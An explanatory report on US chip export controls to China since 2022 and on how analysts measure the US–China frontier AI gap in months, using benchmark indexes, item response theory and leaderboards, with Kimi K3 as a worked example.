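# Estimates of the US–China gap in frontier AI models and what they show about chip export controls

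## The chip export controls and the two readings of the gap

The US–China gap in frontier AI is the difference in capability between American companies' best AI models and Chinese companies' best. Analysts usually express it as the number of months since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips these models need and of the equipment for making those chips. Supporters of these export controls cite the gap as proof that they work, and opponents as proof that they fail.

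### Frontier models and their need for chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can be at the frontier in January and well behind it by December. Today's frontier models are large language models, which learn to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Such a model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets. The developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that came next, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

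Training a model takes a great deal of simple arithmetic. A round figure for a large model is 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years, while 50,000 working in parallel would need 23 days. Real clusters take two or three times as long because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Memory speed and the speed of links between chips therefore matter as well as arithmetic speed, and the American rules have at various times limited all three.

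Serving a finished model to users also takes chips. The model repeats its calculation for every word it produces for each user, and recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Research requires additional chips because a developer tries many small training runs before a large one. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between training a bigger model, testing more ideas and taking on more customers.

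### The developers, and open and closed models

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI also compete near the front. Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) lists their recent releases. DeepSeek, a startup, shook stock markets around the world with its R1 model in January 2025 and previewed V4 in April 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and the e-commerce group Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July.

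Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. The leading American models are closed. Their developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, so they can monitor how customers use a model and cut off accounts. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The difference also affects comparisons between the two countries, because outsiders can test an open-weight model on their own machines for as long as they need, but can test a closed model only after its developer releases it, and only on the developer's terms.

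### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send advanced computing chips, or computers containing them, to China. For most applications it set a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. The rule also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology. This was essential because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan.

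The other half of the rule targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese plant that made logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or more advanced, working-memory chips of 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with 128 layers or more. The equipment controls applied immediately. A ban on Americans helping such plants without a licence took effect on 12 October, and the controls on AI chips took effect on 21 October.

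The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers that kept nearly all of the arithmetic speed. Chinese companies could buy it legally because Nvidia had cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second.

A year later the government closed that route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November. The rule replaced link speed with two other measures. One was "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The other was performance per unit of chip area. The bureau also extended the licence requirement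 to dozens of countries from which chips might be re-exported to China, and to firms with a Chinese parent company wherever they operate. In the same document it answered comments on the first rule, including a constituent's warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The bureau replied that it shared concerns about controls that disadvantage American companies, and that it meant to keep these as focused as possible.

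In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to the export controls. The Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in its last days. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule created licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the parameters of closed AI models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

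Policy on individual chips moved back and forth. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and in July it said it would grant them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, relaxed the controls more. It moved the Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, along with AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The conditions are strict as written. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, exports may not delay any American order, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Chips above the TPP limit of 21,000,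 including Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, stayed under presumption of denial.

During 2026 attention shifted to Chinese companies that use American chips without importing them. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned firm outside China. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note on the guidance by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces that requirement to the November 2023 rule and explains that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule left it in place. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned. Investigators were meanwhile looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China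 from indirect access* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

The newest rule followed within days. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes its terms. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.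 The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

That is the law in early December 2026, but Congress may soon change it. Since at least July, lawmakers have been trying to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give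 Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and put limits on remote access into law. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line. None of the three had become law by 5 December. The H200 could still be licensed case by case, though Nvidia had stopped selling it under licence.

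### What officials said the controls were for

Whether the export controls work depends on their goal, and American officials have given more than one. In 2022 they spoke mainly about weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, then the head of the bureau, said the goal was to keep sensitive technology with military uses away from China's military, intelligence and security services. The controls also cover civilian buyers. In the part of the rule about chip plants, the bureau gave one reason for this, arguing that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in a forbidden use.

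Keeping a lead was also an aim from the start. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security connected the two aims, saying that developers train advanced AI models on the controlled chips, that such models can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted them in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

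By 2026 the US lead had become a main justification for chip export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the H200 decision by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and said the conditions on sales were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a narrower purpose for the November rule, which is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). But John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, predicted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race."

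These aims need different tests. If the purpose is to keep advanced AI out of Chinese weapons and surveillance, the relevant evidence is what China's army and police use. A comparison of commercial models is only indirect evidence of that, and an army may be content with a year-old model. If the purpose is a lead, the gap between the best models is much more relevant, but none of these statements specifies how long a lead would count as success. The gap alone cannot show whether the lead is "as large as possible", as Sullivan put it, because that requires a comparison with the lead the United States would have had without the controls.

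### The two readings

Tighter controls have support in both parties. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, champions the AI Overwatch Act, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three bills. Senate Democrats also pressed President Trump over his dealings with China when Xi Jinping visited in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Scissors and Wong, writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accuse Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the AI race (*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, 2026). Anthropic wants tighter controls too, as Seth reported from a security conference in July (*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). On the other side, Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asks Congress in a column to protect American technology without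 harming the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). The Chinese government also objects, arguing that the curbs threaten global supply chains.

Supporters of the controls argue that the gap shows the controls work. China has excellent researchers, ample money and a government that set out to lead the world in AI by 2030, yet four years after the first rule its best models still trail the American ones. Supporters attribute this to a shortage of computing power, which Chinese developers lack because the United States and its allies refuse to sell it to them. If China could buy better chips, they argue, the United States would lose its lead.

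Opponents argue that the controls have failed to hold China back. When the controls began, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), and Chinese developers have since closed most of that distance while the controls were in force. In the opponents' view, scarcity led Chinese engineers to learn to get more out of each chip and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, while American companies lost sales and influence in one of the largest markets in the world.

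## How a capability gap is expressed in months

Tests of AI models produce scores, such as the share of problems a model solves. To turn a difference in scores into months, an analyst also needs the dates on which earlier models reached each score and a rule for matching the trailing model to one of those dates. The result depends heavily on the choice of test and rule. In July 2026, one analyst put the Chinese model Kimi K3 anywhere from five weeks to eleven months behind.

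### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap, the usual measure, is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Analysts can calculate the backward-looking gap from past results, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's chips and staff and about how much AI itself will speed up the work. Below, "gap" and "lag" without qualification mean the backward-looking gap.

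A gap in months can measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two figures are equal only when both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is 6 points behind on some scale. If the leader has been gaining 12 points a year, it was at the follower's level six months ago. If the follower gains only 8 points a year, it will need nine months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

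### Counting from models or from trend lines

Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a follower's score almost never exactly matches that of an earlier American model. The simplest solution is to take the American frontier model that scored just below or just above the follower and count the time since its release. Using the weaker model overstates the lag, because the follower is already better than that model, while using the stronger one understates it. Reporting both gives upper and lower bounds on the lag.

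The width of the bracket depends on when developers happen to release their models. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best American score on this scale rose by 2.0 points in the 104 days between the releases of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3, released 16 days later in April 2025, raised it by another 2.4 points. A follower that scored between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had a bracket more than three months wide, while one that scored slightly higher, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, would have had a bracket of about two weeks.

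Epoch AI uses a version of this rule to compare the US and China. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. At the recent pace of American progress, one point corresponds to almost four weeks, so a small revision to a score can match a Chinese model to a different American one and change the gap by a month or more.

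Interpolation turns the bracket into a single number. If the follower's score is a quarter of the way from the weaker American model's score to the stronger one's, the analyst picks the date a quarter of the way between their releases. This assumes that American capability rose steadily between the two dates, although no American model released had the intermediate score. The result also looks more exact than it is, because all three scores have margins of error.

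The remaining option is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure how many months apart the lines are. scaling01 prefers this method because it depends less on any one release and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body inside the US Department of Commerce, also fits such lines in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI includes only models that beat every earlier model from the same country, and the lines start with o1, the first frontier model trained to reason at length before it answers.

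The trend line's starting point matters because the speed of progress has changed. Epoch found that the frontier gained 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has gained 14 a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A single straight line through both periods would misdate many models. A trend line would also be slow to reflect a sudden leap by a Chinese developer, because one new point would barely move it. The published gap would stay too large until more models performed at the new level.

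### Item response theory

All these methods need scores that are comparable across models and years, which raw benchmark results are not. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from school testing, deals with both problems by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale.

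The analyst starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. Each cell records whether the model succeeded or failed, and many may be empty because the model never attempted the task. A computer gives each model a starting score for ability and each task a starting score for difficulty, then uses them to predict the chance of success in each filled cell. It adjusts all the scores together until the predictions fit the results as closely as possible. Two models that share no tasks can still be compared if other models link them, much as two chess players who have never met can be ranked through common opponents.

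CAISI uses the simplest form, the one-parameter model. If a model has ability θ (theta) and a task has difficulty δ (delta), then

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing a strong model's odds by a weak model's odds on the same task cancels δ, so the stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task.

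CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and solves the task about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 61% of the time if V4 solves it 10% of the time, and 99.6% of the time if V4 solves it 95% of the time, so the two models look almost the same on the easier task.

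The same difference in ability can therefore appear as 51 percentage points or as 5, depending on the tasks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how hard the tests were and how fast American scores on them had been rising.

Epoch's index uses a related formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It predicts a model's overall score on each benchmark, instead of its success on single tasks, as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because the benchmark then separates models sharply around one level of ability instead of gradually over a wide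 range, as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Only differences between C and D affect the predictions, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The other scores can shift whenever Epoch adds results and refits the formula. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 160 in July 2026 and 162.5 in the 1 September data, so a gap calculated from scores published on different dates can be wrong by weeks.

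Both formulas describe a model by a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. A national gap measured this way is also an average over skills, so a trailing country that concentrates on a few skills can be level in some and far behind in others.

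### Kimi K3 measured several ways

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). scaling01 then calculated the gap on both the ECI and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten benchmarks.

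| Scale | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Interpolation | 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI | Interpolation | 5.3 |
| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI | Forward-looking, to the level of Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |

K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, a score that the company's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as comparable to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, which gives the 1.6 months in the table. Fable 5, which scored higher than K3, came out 37 days before it, which gives the 1.2 months. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3 from the first test results. That placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro,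 released on 5 March.

Most of the difference between the two scales comes from what they test. By scaling01's count, 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. The index doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 was much weaker at hard mathematics. The ECI includes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. K3 solved about 39% of them, while some American models solved nearly 90%, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch's data. K3 also trailed in computer security. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack, and it completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

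The ECI estimates of 5.3 and 6.1 months differ for another reason, which is that GPT-5.3 Codex was a little weak for its release date. In Epoch's September data, the American trend line passes that model's score in mid-January, more than three weeks before its release, which is about the size of the difference. K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, as the blogger thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3*. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two methods disagree because K3 did better than the Chinese trend predicted, and scaling01 left open whether it was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. If the trend lines are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI.

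For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 estimated a score of 161 from Anthropic's version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's steeper trend line reaches it on 23 December 2026.

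The resulting 11 and 8.6 months are counted from the April launch of Mythos Preview, so they measure the expected delay between that launch and the first Chinese equal. Strictly, the forward-looking gap is the time still to go, which was between five and eight months when K3 was released. Part of the apparent jump from 6 months looking backward to 11 looking forward therefore comes from starting the count three months before K3's release.

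Epoch has since given K3 a score of 157.3. This is still between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimated lag is still 4.4 to 5.3 months, and interpolation now gives 4.9. Epoch's 90% interval for the score is 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the lower figure in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so given the uncertainty in this one score, the lag could be anywhere from about three months to a little over seven. That range is wider than the differences between counting methods on the same scale.

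The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. It shrinks when the follower releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. K3 was 5.1 months behind the American trend line when it came out. By 1 September the lag had grown to 6.7 months, because no Chinese model in Epoch's data of that date had passed K3. Estimates therefore tend to be lowest in the week of a big Chinese release.

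### Why release dates mislead

Every figure above dates a capability from a model's release, but the developer has the model earlier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to partners who would use it to defend software against attacks. The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the caution to the risk that people could misuse such capabilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

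Anthropic thus reached roughly this level in February, April or June, depending on whether one counts use by its own staff, by partners or by the public. February is the least certain date because the version in use then may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested. June is the right date for measuring what American businesses can buy. February is more relevant to a race between developers, because a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one benefits from the first day of internal use.

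The same correction applies to the follower, because Moonshot also had K3 before announcing it. The gap between when the two models were ready equals the gap between their release dates, plus the American developer's delay, minus the Chinese developer's. Equal delays cancel out, but if the American developer waits six weeks and the Chinese developer waits two, release dates understate the gap by about a month. scaling01 thinks American developers test for safety much more thoroughly and that this could add about a month. That is a guess, because developers seldom disclose when a model was ready, which is also why scaling01 used official release dates.

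Holding back a model affects some estimates more than others. Including Mythos Preview did not change K3's bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because K3 scored far below it. Including the model changes the forward-looking gap much more, because it raises the level the follower has to reach and can steepen the American trend line. CAISI's May 2026 chart compared only publicly released models, while its July assessment of GLM-5.2 also reported results for Mythos Preview.

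Restrictions can also lower the measured scores of models that are on sale. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests about sensitive subjects, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers handled them. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the older Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the index's tasks in its place. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, the restricted version. CAISI tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. When safeguards lower an American model's score, the gap with Chinese models looks smaller than the real gap in ability, though not necessarily smaller than the gap in what an ordinary customer can get done.

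The number of months in a given gap depends on how fast the leader was improving. K3 scored 5.2 points less than Fable 5. At the American pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, that gap equals about four and a half months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for the earlier kind of model, it would equal more than ten. The same gap in points therefore converts to fewer months when the leader improves faster, even as the leader pulls further ahead in points. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, almost 9 points above K3, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

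## Benchmark indexes and public leaderboards

The estimates for Kimi K3 describe one model in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI made the same kind of comparison for 2023 to 2025 and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the ECI in those years was American. The gap often looks smaller on public leaderboards, and on some a Chinese model has ranked first or close to it.

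### Epoch's estimate for 2023–2025

Epoch first listed each model that had its country's highest ECI score at release. It dropped the earliest model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Chinese startup Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because its data begin in January 2023 and neither model was likely at the true frontier. It then calculated the lag for each day, with its usual one-point allowance for ties.

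The 14-month figure is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek's release of V2 in May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 was the first Chinese model to reach the level of the original GPT-4. It scored 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8, so it counts as equal only because of the one-point allowance.

Epoch publishes an interval around each score, and the intervals for these two models are wide, at 118.6 to 130.4 for GPT-4 and 118.2 to 128.3 for V2. If V2's true score was at the top of its interval and the other scores were right, V2 was slightly better than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 127.2 and was then four weeks old. If V2's true score was at the bottom, it was closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022, and the gap was about 17 months. The range of possible gaps is so wide because the best American scores barely rose in the year after GPT-4, so a small error in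 points becomes a large error in time. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both scores depend on many of the same benchmarks, and a mistake about how hard a benchmark is would tend to move both models in the same direction.

Epoch does not name the models behind the four-month minimum. A likely pair is DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. R1 came out in January 2025 with a score of 139.3, a little over four months after o1-mini, which scored 136.4. Another possible pair is a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out about four months earlier.

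The four-month estimate for R1 is also uncertain, because it depends on ranking R1 below the full o1, which OpenAI had released only five weeks earlier. The full o1 scored 142.3, three points more than R1, but the two intervals overlap. In DeepSeek's own paper, R1 was marginally ahead of o1 on three benchmarks: 79.8% against 79.2% on a mathematics competition, 97.3% against 96.4% on a second set of mathematics problems, and 49.2% against 48.9% on repairing software. If the two models are treated as tied, the estimated gap in January 2025 falls to five weeks.

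The estimated gap for DeepSeek-V3 depends on whether Epoch scores the model's versions together or separately. In its table for the US–China estimate, Epoch uses a single score of 136.5 for both the original V3, from December 2024, and a March 2025 update. That puts V3 level with o1-mini, which came out three and a half months before the original V3. In an earlier table, from October 2025, Epoch scored the two versions separately and gave the original 132.3. At that level, the nearest older American leader is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, which makes the gap at V3's launch six months.

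The seven-month average is more reliable than either extreme because errors in single scores partly cancel out, but the lag has varied widely over time. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's o3, released in April. The best Chinese score was 145.3, against 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag had grown to about nine months. By July 2026, K3 had reduced the lag to about five months.

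### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. From January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounds to three, and an average difference of 7 points. From January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a difference of 8 points.

These lags are short partly because Epoch used a generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up. For the 2026 estimate, it took random samples from its full collection of benchmark results, allowing repeats, and refitted the index to each sample. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

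The two rules give different lags for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. The top American score was last below that in November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so by the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 and led until early February 2026. If the generous rule counts K2.6 as equal to that model, the lag is about two and a half months.

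The 8-point difference provides a check on both rules. At the recent American pace of 14 points a year, it corresponds to almost seven months. That is much closer to the strict figure of six months than to the generous one, so six months is the better estimate of how long ago American developers had an equally good model.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the open–closed gap is usually close to the US–China gap. The two gaps differ when the best open model is American. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no open–closed gap, but Chinese models were still around the level of GPT-4. The gaps can also differ when a leading Chinese model is closed, as with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was offered only through an API. Llama and the generous matching rule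 probably explain most of the difference between Epoch's average open–closed gap of three months and its average US–China gap of seven months, which cover nearly the same years.

Epoch gives two reasons why the open–closed estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more to public benchmarks. American companies also hold back some of their most capable models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. Both reasons also apply to the US–China gap.

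### Arena and Stanford's AI Index

Arena (formerly LMArena) ranks models by votes instead of test results. A visitor to its website types a request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models wrote them. Arena gives each model a score and adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the votes as well as possible. The formula has the same form as CAISI's, with a second model in place of the task:

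chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64%, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%.

In July 2026, K3 became the first Chinese model to take first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding. The Decoder gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By Arena's rating formula, K3 should beat Fable 5 in about 57% of comparisons and Sol in about 59%. Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's overall leaderboard by mid-2026, but none had taken and held first place, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which tracks a prediction that a Chinese developer would do so. It also reports that the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, concluded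 that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

Writers often express such differences as percentages, as China Daily did with "around 3 percent." Such a percentage has little meaning on a scale like Arena's, where predicted votes depend on the difference in points. If two models score 1,500 and 1,545, the second is 3% higher and should win about 56% of the votes between them. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the difference to 1.8% without changing any predicted vote.

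Even the 45-point lead can hide a large difference in ability, because most requests are easy for both models. Suppose votes split evenly on 80% of requests, and the stronger model wins nine times out of ten on the rest. It then wins 58% of all votes, which is a lead of only 56 points. An engineer or mathematician who sends only hard problems will notice the difference far more often than a visitor who asks for a recipe or a short program.

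Voters also have to recognize the better answer. They can see at a glance whether a web page looks good and works, but few can check a long proof. They may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. K3 led in front-end coding in the same month that it solved fewer than half as many of Epoch's hardest mathematics problems as the best American models.

A narrow margin in votes can therefore correspond to a lag of many months. Converting the margin into time would require knowing how quickly new American models had been gaining votes over older ones. If each new American model beats the previous one only slightly more than half the time, because the previous one already satisfied most visitors, a Chinese model with a small deficit can be several releases behind. "Effectively closed" fairly describes what many users experience, but it does not show that Chinese developers have caught up on the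 hardest work.

### Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index

In 2026, Chinese models came closer to the top on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index than on any other index. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic's Fable 5 at 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Moonshot's K3 at 57. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 followed at 54, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both scored 51. Moonshot was ahead of every American company except Anthropic and OpenAI.

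Some observers took this as the end of a long-standing lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) was more cautious, warning on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind frontier closed models, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

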